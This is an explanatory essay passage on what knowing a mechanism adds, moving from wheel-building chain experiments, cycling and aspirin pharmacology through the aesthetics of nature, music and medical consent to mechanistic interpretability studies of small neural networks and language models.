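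Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, repeated part of the experiment in Lyon with new tests that left out this option. In their chains, understanding rose along with speed, which is good evidence that the Lille result doesn't always hold. It doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster, because people who handle faster wheels may learn more from them.

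A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, tested 90 people in 18 chains in Gothenburg for *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). Wheel speeds rose again. The researchers also marked each written theory out of 4, and the average rose by about 0.4 points with each person from the first to the fourth in the chain. It fell for the fifth, perhaps because nobody would read that person's theory. People with better theories tended to build faster wheels, but people with higher scores on the comparison test did not. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because participants practise building wheels but then have to compare pictures of them. All their chains passed on theories, however, so their result is consistent with the slight advantage of the Lille chains that did the same.

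Other critics question what the experiment could show even with a better test. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes the researcher Morin, who notes that the participants "do not tinker at random" and avoided obviously bad wheels. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, complains that "causal understanding" is an unclear term in this debate. Osiurak's group, for instance, doesn't make clear whether people reason about tools in a special way or just apply ordinary reasoning to physical things. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, found in a later experiment that one individual learning repeatedly did better than every other arrangement. In Lille nobody had 25 attempts alone, so we don't know whether the chains did better than one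 persistent person would have.

Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, answer that they never claimed reasoning plays no part, only that a tool can improve without its makers understanding it any better. The Lille chains support this, and the later experiments don't refute it, since one clear case is enough to show that this can happen, though not that it usually does. Interviews with skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, suggest that they understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in a bow but not others, and some of their choices seemed to follow custom.

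Participants in the wheel experiment also saw their speed after every attempt, so they could keep a change that helped without knowing why it did. Doctors often lack such direct feedback on whether a treatment helps. A doctor prescribing flecainide could see the extra heartbeats disappear within days, but she had too few patients to notice that the drug more than doubled their risk of dying.

### Riding a bicycle

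Skills can improve in the same way, by trial and error. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example of a cyclist in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A rider who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the bicycle then follows a curve that pushes her upright again. The radius of the curve that balances a given lean is

r = v²/(g tan θ)

where v is the speed, θ is the angle of the lean and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A rider leaning by 5 degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres at 5 metres per second, but only about 7 metres at half that speed. Almost no cyclist knows this formula, and Polanyi pointed out that learning it wouldn't help anyone to ride. He called knowledge that people have but can't put into words "tacit".

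In 2015, the American engineer Destin Sandlin showed that someone can understand how a tool works without being able to use it. A friend built him a bicycle whose front wheel turned left when the handlebars turned right. Sandlin knew exactly what was different, but he took eight months to learn to ride it. A formula for balancing a bicycle would be much more useful to someone designing a robot to ride one, because the designer has to specify movements that a human rider can make without describing them.

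### What knowing the mechanism adds

Copying a successful method works as long as conditions stay the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who has to adapt a method, perhaps because the usual materials have run out, often needs to know why it worked. Its example of copying is the preparation of manioc, a root that can release cyanide. People in the Amazon remove the poison by scraping, soaking and cooking the root over several days, though they may not be able to say what each step does. A cook who left out a step to save time could notice nothing wrong, because small doses of cyanide take years to cause harm. If she knew which steps removed the poison, she would know which ones she could safely shorten.

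Knowing the mechanism can also show why a treatment has failed. Many people take a small daily aspirin to prevent heart attacks. Aspirin permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the blood cells that start clots, and platelets can't make more of it. Ibuprofen blocks the same enzyme, but only for a few hours. If a patient takes ibuprofen first, it keeps aspirin away from the enzyme until most of the aspirin has left the blood. The ibuprofen then wears off and the platelets work normally again. A trial might show that aspirin protects people less well when they also take ibuprofen, but someone who knows the mechanism can also suggest a remedy, which is to take the aspirin first.

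William Harvey Research's *Sir John Vane FRS* credits Vane's discovery with leading to the use of low doses of aspirin for the heart. Doctors still had to test the idea. The ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, gave 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks either aspirin or a placebo for a month. Within five weeks, 9.4 per cent of those on aspirin had died from heart attacks, strokes and similar causes, compared with 11.8 per cent of those on the placebo.

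Doctors can sometimes prevent harm without knowing its mechanism. In the early 1980s, American researchers found that children who took aspirin for flu or chickenpox were more likely to develop Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that damages the brain and liver. Although nobody has fully explained the connection, reported cases in the United States fell after health authorities warned parents, from 555 in 1980 to no more than two a year in the mid-1990s.

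Knowing a mechanism is most useful for designing something new. By the early 1990s biologists knew that cyclooxygenase comes in two forms, one that protects the stomach and one that produces much of the pain and swelling of arthritis. The second form has a slightly larger active site, and chemists used this difference to design drugs that block it and mostly spare the first. In 2003 Vane and Botting expected people with arthritis to switch to these drugs and use less aspirin. In 2004 Merck withdrew one of them, rofecoxib, because a trial had found 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events per 100 patients a year on the drug, compared with 0.78 on a placebo.

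The drug had done what its designers intended, but the second form of the enzyme also helps the body make prostacyclin, which prevents clots. Vane had helped discover prostacyclin in 1976. In 1999 the pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald and his colleagues had found that a drug of this kind lowered prostacyclin in healthy volunteers, and they raised the possibility that it could lead to clots. That gave researchers a good reason to look for heart attacks, but they still had to count them to learn how many the drug caused.

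## Appreciating a phenomenon without knowing its mechanism

The navy's ignorance of vitamin C mattered because sailors relied on lime juice to stay healthy. It is less obvious what people lose by admiring a rainbow without knowing how it forms, since they don't rely on it for anything.

To "appreciate" something can mean to enjoy it for what it is, as a woman does when she stops her car to look at a rainbow. It can also mean to grasp its significance, as when a doctor says that a patient doesn't appreciate how ill he is. The patient may be able to repeat the diagnosis word for word without having taken in what it means for him. Some philosophers think that appreciation in the first sense requires scientific knowledge.

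### Rainbows and flowers

At a dinner in London in December 1817, the poet John Keats and the essayist Charles Lamb agreed that Isaac Newton had destroyed the poetry of the rainbow by reducing it to the colours of a prism. Keats returned to the complaint in *Lamia* (1820), writing that philosophy, meaning natural science, would "unweave a rainbow".

The physicist Richard Feynman took the opposite view in a 1981 television interview. An artist friend had told him that scientists take a flower apart and make it dull. Feynman replied that he could enjoy the flower's colour too, and could also think about its cells and why it was coloured at all. He reasoned that if flowers evolved colours to attract insects, insects can see colour, and he wondered whether they also have some sense of beauty. He thought knowing such things could only add to his enjoyment. Richard Dawkins defended a similar view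 in his 1998 book *Unweaving the Rainbow*.

In "Joy in the Merely Real" (2008), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that everything real can be explained, so people who can enjoy only what is beyond explanation will have nothing real to enjoy. In another essay, he noted that Keats blamed philosophy for emptying the "gnomed mine" as well as for unweaving the rainbow. Science ended belief in the gnomes, which had never existed, but the rainbow is still there.

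Knowing how a rainbow forms can also help people see more of it. Sunlight bends as it enters a raindrop, reflects off the back and bends again on its way out. Red light emerges most strongly at about 42 degrees from the point opposite the sun, and violet at about 40. Someone who knows this will stand with her back to the sun, and won't expect to see a rainbow from level ground when the sun is higher than 42 degrees. She may also look for the fainter second bow, which appears at about 51 degrees with its colours reversed.

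Keats may still have been right about some people. If a man loves rainbows because he thinks nobody can explain them, a physics lesson could spoil them for him. Feynman was describing his own experience, which other people may not share. But neither Keats nor Feynman thought that appreciating something requires knowing its mechanism. Keats feared that explanation would take away a pleasure people already had, and Feynman never denied that his friend could see the flower's beauty.

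### Carlson's argument from correct categories

The philosopher Allen Carlson thinks that appreciating nature properly requires knowledge. *Nature, Aesthetic Judgment, and Objectivity* (Carlson, 1981) starts from Kendall Walton's theory of how people judge art. For example, someone who takes Picasso's *Guernica* for an impressionist painting may find its many angular, block-like shapes awkward, because impressionists didn't usually paint such shapes. If she sees it as a cubist painting, she expects the shapes, and they no longer seem awkward.

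Walton calls a feature standard for a category if it helps place a thing in that category, variable if members of the category differ in it, and contra-standard if it tends to rule a thing out of the category. Parsons, in *Nature Appreciation, Science and Positive Aesthetics*, gives the example of a living room with a sink. The room looks chaotic even if the sink matches the furniture, because a sink is contra-standard for living rooms.

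Walton argued that "*Guernica* is awkward" is false because the painting's correct category is cubism. Four things support this category: the painting has many standard features of cubism, it is better when seen as cubist, Picasso expected people to see it that way, and his society recognised cubism as a style. The last two can't apply to mountains or animals, because no artist made them, so Walton suggested that judgements about nature may be true only relative to a category. A small elephant looks delicate to us, but it would look massive to people who knew only a race of miniature elephants, and neither judgement would be wrong.

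Carlson finds this hard to accept. He thinks it is true that the Grand Tetons, a mountain range in Wyoming, are majestic, and false that they are dumpy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The aesthetic qualities that a natural thing seems to have depend on the category in which someone perceives it.
2. Some aesthetic judgements about nature are simply true and others simply false.
3. That is possible only if some categories are correct for natural things and others are incorrect.
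4. Naturalists and scientists discover the correct categories, as they discovered that whales are mammals and not fish.
5. So anyone who wants to judge nature correctly has to know which categories things belong to, and how to perceive them in those categories.

Carlson supports the first step with an example from the philosopher Ronald Hepburn. A man walking across a wide stretch of sand and mud enjoys its wild emptiness. Then he realises that the tide is out and he is walking on ground that is seabed for half the day, and the place begins to feel weird. Dry ground, which is standard for a beach, is contra-standard for a seabed.

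The whale is Carlson's best-known example. In a 1984 essay he described it as graceful and majestic when people see it as a mammal, but lumbering and oafish if they take it for a fish. Perhaps this is because a fish would look unwell if it kept coming to the surface, as a mammal does to breathe.

The fourth step needs more support, since a thing's scientific category might have nothing to do with its beauty. Carlson imagines two coastlines that look alike, one carved by the sea and the other built by engineers. A visitor who thinks the artificial coast is natural will miss the engineers' skill and admire the effects of erosion that never happened. Carlson also argues on ethical grounds that people who see natural things as what they are will make better decisions about protecting them.

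Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't require anyone to know a complete mechanism. People who know that a whale breathes air and suckles its young can recognise it as a mammal without knowing how its lungs pass oxygen into its blood. A visitor to the coast needs to know only one fact about how it formed, that waves shaped it and not bulldozers. Carlson says that serious appreciation takes "something like the knowledge and experience of the naturalist", but one of the naturalists he names is John James Audubon, the painter of American birds. Audubon died eight years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, so he could not have learned from it how species evolve.

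### The waterfall

The philosopher Noël Carroll thinks that even this is too much to require. His main example in *On Being Moved by Nature* is someone standing under a thundering waterfall, excited by its grandeur. Carroll counts this as appreciation, though it takes no knowledge of natural history. Carlson had also argued that because nature has no frame, we need science to know what to pay attention to. Carroll replies that the noise, height and force of the water draw the attention of anyone with human senses.

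Carroll also denies that aesthetic judgements need scientific categories to be true or false. Emotions can be appropriate or inappropriate to their objects. It is appropriate to fear an oncoming tank, because it is dangerous, but not to fear chicken soup while believing it to be harmless. Excitement at a waterfall's grandeur is appropriate if the waterfall really is huge. If someone objects that it is tiny compared with the galaxy, we can answer that it is huge compared with a human being. Carroll says he could be moved by a blue whale's size and force even if he thought it was a fish. He accepts that Carlson has described one good way of appreciating nature, but denies that it is the only one.

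Carlson's answer depends on what "appreciation" means. In *Nature, Aesthetic Appreciation, and Knowledge* (1995), he argues that appreciating anything means first sizing it up and then responding to it accordingly, so an emotion alone isn't appreciation. The British Admiralty used the word for sizing up when, after the First World War, it asked Winston Churchill for an appreciation of the Battle of Jutland, meaning an assessment of it. The visitor to the waterfall does size it up, because she knows that a great deal of water is falling a long way. But Carlson thinks this knowledge comes from common sense of the kind that science grew out of, and he concludes that Carroll has described only the most minimal level of appreciation in this sense.

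This answer protects Carlson's thesis by making it much weaker. If it is enough to know that a lot of water is falling, almost everyone who has seen a waterfall meets the requirement. Carlson can still say that a geologist's appreciation is richer, but then he is claiming, as Feynman did, that knowledge adds to appreciation, not that appreciation requires science.

### Which facts matter

The British philosopher Malcolm Budd accepts that nature should be appreciated as nature and that science can enhance the experience. But he points out in *Aesthetics of Nature* that people can judge a flower beautiful without knowing that it is the plant's sexual organ. He also argues that a natural thing belongs to many correct categories. A Shetland pony looks cute compared with other horses, but it may be large for a Shetland. An artist's intentions can settle which category to use for a painting, but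 nothing similar settles it for a pony.

Carlson also needs to say which facts are relevant. Budd asks whether the sun's distance from the earth matters to someone watching a sunset, and quotes the philosopher Robert Stecker on the tidal flat. After learning that it is sometimes seabed, the walker could learn the physics of tides, then the biology of the mud, and so on indefinitely. Franklin-Hall raised a similar difficulty about where mechanistic explanations should stop. We can use a question with a clear contrast to decide which details an explanation needs, but someone enjoying a view usually isn't asking a question.

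Emily Brady gives imagination the role Carlson gives science. Someone holding a smooth pebble might picture the sea rolling it about for centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Aesthetics* (2024), Brady limits which imaginings count by requiring people to "imagine well". She thinks picturing a lamb in baby clothes, for example, is sentimental and distracts from the lamb. Brady doesn't require expert knowledge, which helps when local people without scientific training want a say in what happens to a landscape. But "well" is vague, and the pebble example works partly because the sea really did smooth the pebble.

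Mistakes about nature can still affect how we appreciate it. The teaching notes *Malcolm Budd, from The Aesthetic Appreciation of Nature* describe someone who is thrilled because she thinks she has seen an ivory-billed woodpecker, a bird thought to be extinct. The thrill disappears when she learns that the bird was a pileated woodpecker, which is fairly common. Stecker has since proposed that taking a whale for a fish is an aesthetic mistake only if the person could reasonably be expected to know better.

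The narrator of Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (1851) insists that a whale is "a spouting fish with a horizontal tail", although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. He misclassifies the whale, but he isn't puzzled when it comes up to breathe, and few people have described whales with more admiration. This suggests that knowing how a whale lives helps people appreciate it, and that they can know this without classifying it correctly.

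### Listening to music

A similar dispute about music is whether listeners have to grasp how the parts of a piece fit together to appreciate it. Many concertgoers couldn't describe the plan of a typical movement in sonata form, in which the composer introduces themes in two keys, develops them through other keys and brings them back in the first key.

The American philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued in *Music in the Moment* (1997) that listeners can appreciate a piece of music without knowing its overall plan. Building on the Victorian writer Edmund Gurney, he held that someone has a basic understanding of a piece if she can follow it from moment to moment, hearing each passage grow out of the last and lead to the next. In his view, knowing the plan may add something, but most of the enjoyment comes from the individual passages and how they connect.

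Peter Kivy, another American philosopher of music, replied that many listeners do think about large-scale form and that doing so is an important part of their enjoyment. Haydn, for instance, sometimes brings back his opening theme too early and in the wrong key. Only a listener who is waiting for the real return can enjoy this trick, because someone who isn't expecting a return can't be fooled. Levinson could say that the second listener misses the trick but still enjoys hearing the theme again.

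Several experiments suggest that large-scale form has little effect on what people hear. In 1987 the musicologist Nicholas Cook played music students pieces that either ended in their original key or had been rewritten to end in another. With pieces longer than about a minute, the students did not reliably prefer the originals. In 1996 the psychologists Barbara Tillmann and Emmanuel Bigand cut piano pieces by Bach, Mozart and Schoenberg into segments of about six seconds and played the segments in reverse order. The reversal made little difference to how listeners rated the music on 29 scales of expressiveness.

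Roni Granot and Nori Jacoby found some sensitivity to musical form in 2011, when they asked people to arrange ten segments of a Mozart sonata movement into a coherent piece. Participants rarely came close to Mozart's order, but they tended to put the tenser passages in the middle, as he had.

These results support Levinson's claim about basic appreciation, since people can evidently respond to music without noticing much of its plan. They are weaker evidence against Kivy, who could say that listeners who know a piece well, or have learned what to listen for, get more from its form than people who hear an unfamiliar recording in a laboratory.

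### Taking in what a fact means for oneself

Before treating patients, doctors normally need their consent, and a patient has to be capable of giving it. In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described four abilities that American courts and doctors use to judge this. The patient should be able to:

- communicate a choice;
- understand what the doctor tells her;
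- appreciate her own situation and the likely consequences of her choice;
- reason about the options.

A patient can show that she understands the information by putting it in her own words. To appreciate it, she also has to accept that she has the illness and that the risks and benefits apply to her.

Suppose a retired physiologist has kidney failure and a psychotic illness. Her blood potassium is 7.5 millimoles per litre; the normal range is about 3.5 to 5. Her doctor recommends dialysis, in which a machine removes the excess, and asks her to explain what the result means.

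She gives a better answer than the doctor could. The resting voltage of a heart cell depends mostly on the ratio of potassium outside the cell to potassium inside. With 4 millimoles per litre outside and 140 inside, potassium is in balance at about −95 millivolts. With 7.5 outside, the balance shifts to about −78. At the higher voltage, many sodium channels stay shut, so electrical signals spread slowly through the heart, and the heart may stop.

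But she refuses dialysis because she is certain the staff have swapped her blood sample for another patient's as part of a plot to kill her. The doctor takes two more samples in front of her and tests them at her bedside. The results are the same, but she says the plotters must have tampered with the machine. She knows the mechanism but fails the test of appreciation because she doesn't believe it is happening to her.

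A builder with kidney failure may know only that his kidneys have stopped clearing something from his blood, that it could stop his heart tonight, and that dialysis can remove it. That is enough for him to appreciate his situation. He could even refuse dialysis and still appreciate it, for example if he accepts that he will die without treatment but doesn't want to spend years attached to a machine.

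Grisso and Appelbaum hold that a patient who disagrees with a doctor fails the test of appreciation only if the patient's belief is seriously unrealistic, results from impaired thinking or emotion, and bears on the decision about treatment. If the hospital had mixed up the physiologist's samples before, asking for another test would be sensible.

In a 1995 study, Grisso and Appelbaum measured understanding, appreciation and reasoning in hospital patients. About 52 per cent of those with schizophrenia scored as impaired on at least one of the three measures, compared with 24 per cent of those with depression and 12 per cent of those with heart disease. Partly different patients were impaired on each measure, so doctors can't assume that a patient who understands the information also appreciates it.

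Appreciation in this sense may leave out something important. In 2003 the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues interviewed ten patients with anorexia nervosa, aged 13 to 21. Most did well on Grisso and Appelbaum's test and knew that the illness could kill them, but some said that being thin mattered more to them than staying alive. Psychiatrists disagree about whether such patients are capable of refusing treatment. More knowledge of how starvation damages the heart would probably not settle that disagreement, since these patients already accepted that they might die.

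## How completely trained neural networks have been explained

Researchers can inspect every part of an artificial neural network but still can't explain most of what it does. Hodgkin and Huxley, by contrast, found equations for the nerve impulse without being able to see the channels that produce it.

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists mostly of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, its weights, and adds up the results. In a common design, it passes on the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron with weights 2 and −3 that receives 5 and 1 passes on 10 − 3 = 7, but if it receives 1 and 5, the total is 2 − 15 = −13, so it passes on 0. A training program, not an engineer, sets the weights. It starts with random ones, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs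 with the right answers and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error.

Anyone who has a trained network's weights can read each one and, given enough time, redo the whole calculation by hand. But a large language model, the kind of network that produces text, has billions of weights, and a list of them doesn't show which facts matter, just as a list of the molecules in Putnam's peg doesn't. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the facts that matter by explaining a trained network in terms of its internal computations.

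### Studying a microprocessor like a brain

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording warned neuroscientists that more data might not be enough to explain the brain. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple computers, and studied it with standard neuroscience methods. They had complete data on all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check what the methods found.

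Neuroscientists often learn what a brain area does by seeing what goes wrong when it is missing. Jonas and Kording therefore removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two. Some were needed only for Donkey Kong, so a neuroscientist might have called them Donkey Kong transistors. But a transistor is just a switch, and one of these might belong to a circuit that adds binary digits for any program that needs it.

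Other methods gave similar results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though no part of the chip is designed to represent brightness. None of the analyses revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which is what an engineer would explain first.

The study leaves open whether someone could work out the chip from such data. Jonas and Kording looked at only three games, while a researcher who could write her own programs might run a single addition and see which transistors changed. People who study neural networks can run this kind of test because they can choose any input. But they also often remove a part to see what fails, which can easily mislead them about what the part does, as the Donkey Kong transistors show.

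### Adding on a circle

The best-known attempt to explain a whole neural network is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It studies a very small network trained to do addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37.

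The network was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered those pairs correctly but did badly on the others. It started to get nearly all of the others right only after about 10,000 rounds of training. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds by turning numbers into angles:

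1. It places each number on a circle. In one version, each step from a number to the next turns 14/113 of the way round, or about 44.6 degrees. After removing full turns, 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 50 is at 70.1. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using the rules cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Here the total is 210.3 degrees.
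3. It gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer's place on the circle and the total. The number 37 is at 210.3 degrees, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.
4. It does the same with four other step sizes (35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn), adds up the scores, and picks the answer with the highest total.

The extra circles help because one circle hardly separates the right answer, 37, from some wrong ones. On the first circle, 29 and 45 are each only 3.2 degrees from 37, so they score 0.998, but they are far from it on some of the other circles. If all five circles counted equally, 37 would score 5, while 29 and 45 would each score only about 1.4.

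Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. A formula based on the five circles explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When they removed any one of the five from the output, the network's error rose sharply. They could also describe 433 of the 512 neurons well, each with a simple formula for a single circle. Replacing those neurons' outputs with values from the formulas increased the error by only 3 per cent and changed none of the answers.

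Removing everything from the output except the five circles reduced the error by 70 per cent. So the account describes a slightly better network than the real one, which also does something that interferes a little. By Craver and Kaplan's standard of relevant completeness, an explanation of why the network answers 37 rather than 38 can leave out that interference, but an explanation of why it isn't even more confident in 37 must include it.

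The account also explained why the network's answers to new pairs suddenly improved. Throughout training, the team measured how well the network would do using only the five circles. This performance began to improve after about 1,400 rounds, thousands of rounds before the network's answers to new pairs did. From about round 9,400, training removed what was left of the memorised answers, and the network came to rely on the circles. Someone with only a behavioural model would have seen no progress for most of this time.

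### Later accounts of the same task

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the algorithm Nanda's team had found "completely understandable". In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov claimed "complete interpretability" for a simpler network of his own. But in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues argued that Gromov hadn't shown that trained networks follow his formula. They also pointed out that Nanda's team had described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other.

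In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They gave the name Clock to the method Nanda's team had found, but some of their networks seemed to use a different method, which they named the Pizza. It takes the point inside the circle halfway between the two numbers.

An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, as does the point halfway between 12 and 4, though nearer the centre. The point halfway between 10 and 6 lies towards 8. On a clock, all three pairs add up to 4, and their halfway points are on a single line through the centre. Other totals have other lines, so the network can find the total by working out which line the point is on. This fails for numbers opposite each other, because their halfway point is always the centre, whatever their total. For example, 1 and 7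 add up to 8, while 2 and 8 add up to 10.

Because of this weakness, a Pizza network should give lower scores to right answers when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle, while a Clock network shouldn't. In one network, Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock. The network got 33 per cent of answers right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

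Yip and colleagues then worked out what the neurons do in Pizza networks. The halfway point for 1 and 3 lies towards 2, so the network has to double that angle to reach the answer, 4. Each neuron responds most strongly to halfway points in one direction and raises the score of the answer at twice that angle. With hundreds of neurons spread evenly round the circle, their effects add up to a close approximation of the exact answer, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve.

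Two years after the Pizza paper, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, denied that there were two methods. They downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong's team had trained and found that the numbers reaching the neurons formed the same pattern in both, a filled disc like the Pizza's. They concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". But Zhong's team had measured a clear difference between the two networks' outputs, which still needs explaining if they are right.

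The same group had already proposed a more general account in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), which likened these networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone leaves several possibilities, but only 10 fits both. In the network that adds modulo 113, the first circle narrows the answer to 37 and its neighbours on that circle, such as 29 and 45, and each of the other circles narrows it differently. Clock and Pizza networks both do this, whatever their neurons do in detail. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of circles a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found that it did.

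Every revision of the explanation has kept the circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies that found them, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that networks adding numbers shown as pictures also use periodic features and the rules for adding angles. Researchers have had less success explaining networks that perform related tasks, such as combining two ways of reordering a list. According to a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one team proposed an explanation in 2023, a second team found it incomplete in 2024, and a third found both teams' explanations incomplete in 2025.

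### Testing whether a circuit is complete

Larger networks do many things at once, so researchers usually look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out one computation. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, parts that move information from one word to another. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others stop later heads from picking that name, and the last ones copy the name that remains.

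Wang's team judged the circuit by three standards, including faithfulness and minimality. A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole network. When the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. A circuit is minimal if leaving out any part would make a difference.

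A circuit is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the task, and completeness is the hardest of the standards to test. Wang's team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network and compared the results. If the whole network then performs better, it must contain something useful that the circuit lacks. When the team removed the heads that copy the name, other heads that had contributed little began copying it instead. The team added these backup heads to the circuit, but a search for difficult cases still found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the network quite differently.

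The backup heads resemble the confederates in Skow's example, who would have broken the window if the person who broke it had failed to swing. They explain little about why the model answered "Mary" this time, but anyone who wants to prevent that answer needs to know about them. A description of the circuit that omits them can therefore be complete enough to explain the answer but a poor guide to changing it.

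### Better understanding, shorter proofs

Kelp and Wei could not say how to measure someone's distance from complete understanding. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure something similar for one small task. They trained 151 networks, each with one attention head and no layer of neurons, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

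The team found that the networks copy the numbers they give most weight to, and that increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 61 and 60, 61 gets about 77 per cent of the weight and 60 gets about 23.

Suppose we want to prove that such a network is right at least a certain percentage of the time. We could run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives the exact figure but takes a great deal of computing and requires no understanding. If we know how the network works, we can check a few facts about its weights and deduce how it will do on most inputs. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of doing this, including these:

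| Method of proof | Steps of arithmetic | Unexplained dimensions | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Divide it into three pathways and check each one exhaustively | about 34 million | about 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation of how the pathways work | about 2 million | about 8,000 | 70.2% |

The number of unexplained dimensions is roughly how many separate quantities the proof has to check without using any explanation. Knowing about the three pathways makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Using more of the explanation makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

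The networks are just as accurate whichever proof we use. The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof must allow for the worst case in whatever is left out. If three omitted parts could each change a score by up to 2, the proof must allow for a change of 6, even if the changes nearly always cancel out. Gross and colleagues see this build-up of small errors as a major obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

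*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Running the network on every input proves the most about accuracy. But, as with the geometry of Putnam's peg, someone who knows the explanation that the network copies the largest number can see why it would also be right about inputs she hasn't checked.

### When several circuits pass the same tests

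Tests like these would be less useful if many different explanations could pass them. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One task was "exclusive or", in which the network should output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In a single network, they found dozens of circuits that each did the task perfectly, and many ways to interpret what each one computed. They also found different algorithms that matched the same network.

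A made-up network with two inputs shows how this can happen. Neuron A is on (1) if at least one input is 1, and neuron B is on only if both inputs are 1. The output is A − B, and it counts as on if it is above zero.

| Inputs | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We could say that the output is on when A is on and B is off, or that it is on when exactly one of them is on. Both descriptions fit every row because B is never on without A. But if an experimenter forces B on and A off, the output is −1, which counts as off. Only the first description predicts this, so the second is wrong about how the network works. We could also describe B as signaling "not both" by switching off, but that only renames the same mechanism.

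Some rival explanations are harmless, and we can rule out others with more unusual experiments. When a network contains two circuits that can each do the task, the complete mechanism includes both, as with GPT-2's backup heads.

Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a more serious problem the same year. To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers look for where it stores each of the algorithm's variables, usually allowing only simple translations from the network's numbers to those variables. They then replace a stored value with one from a different input and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter's team proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be made to fit any network if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In their experiments, an algorithm for the task about Mary and John got a perfect score on this test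 even with language models whose weights were still random and which couldn't do the task.

Something has gone wrong if an explanation of how a network does a task also fits a network that can't do it. Researchers could allow only simple translations, since a complicated one can itself perform the computation they credit to the network. But some networks may store information in complicated ways, and nobody has a principled account of how much complexity to allow. Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons, which also passed the usual tests, raise the same problem.

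### What researchers have explained in language models

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published studies of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute to imitate the model's layers of neurons. The substitute has 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affected which others on the way to the answer.

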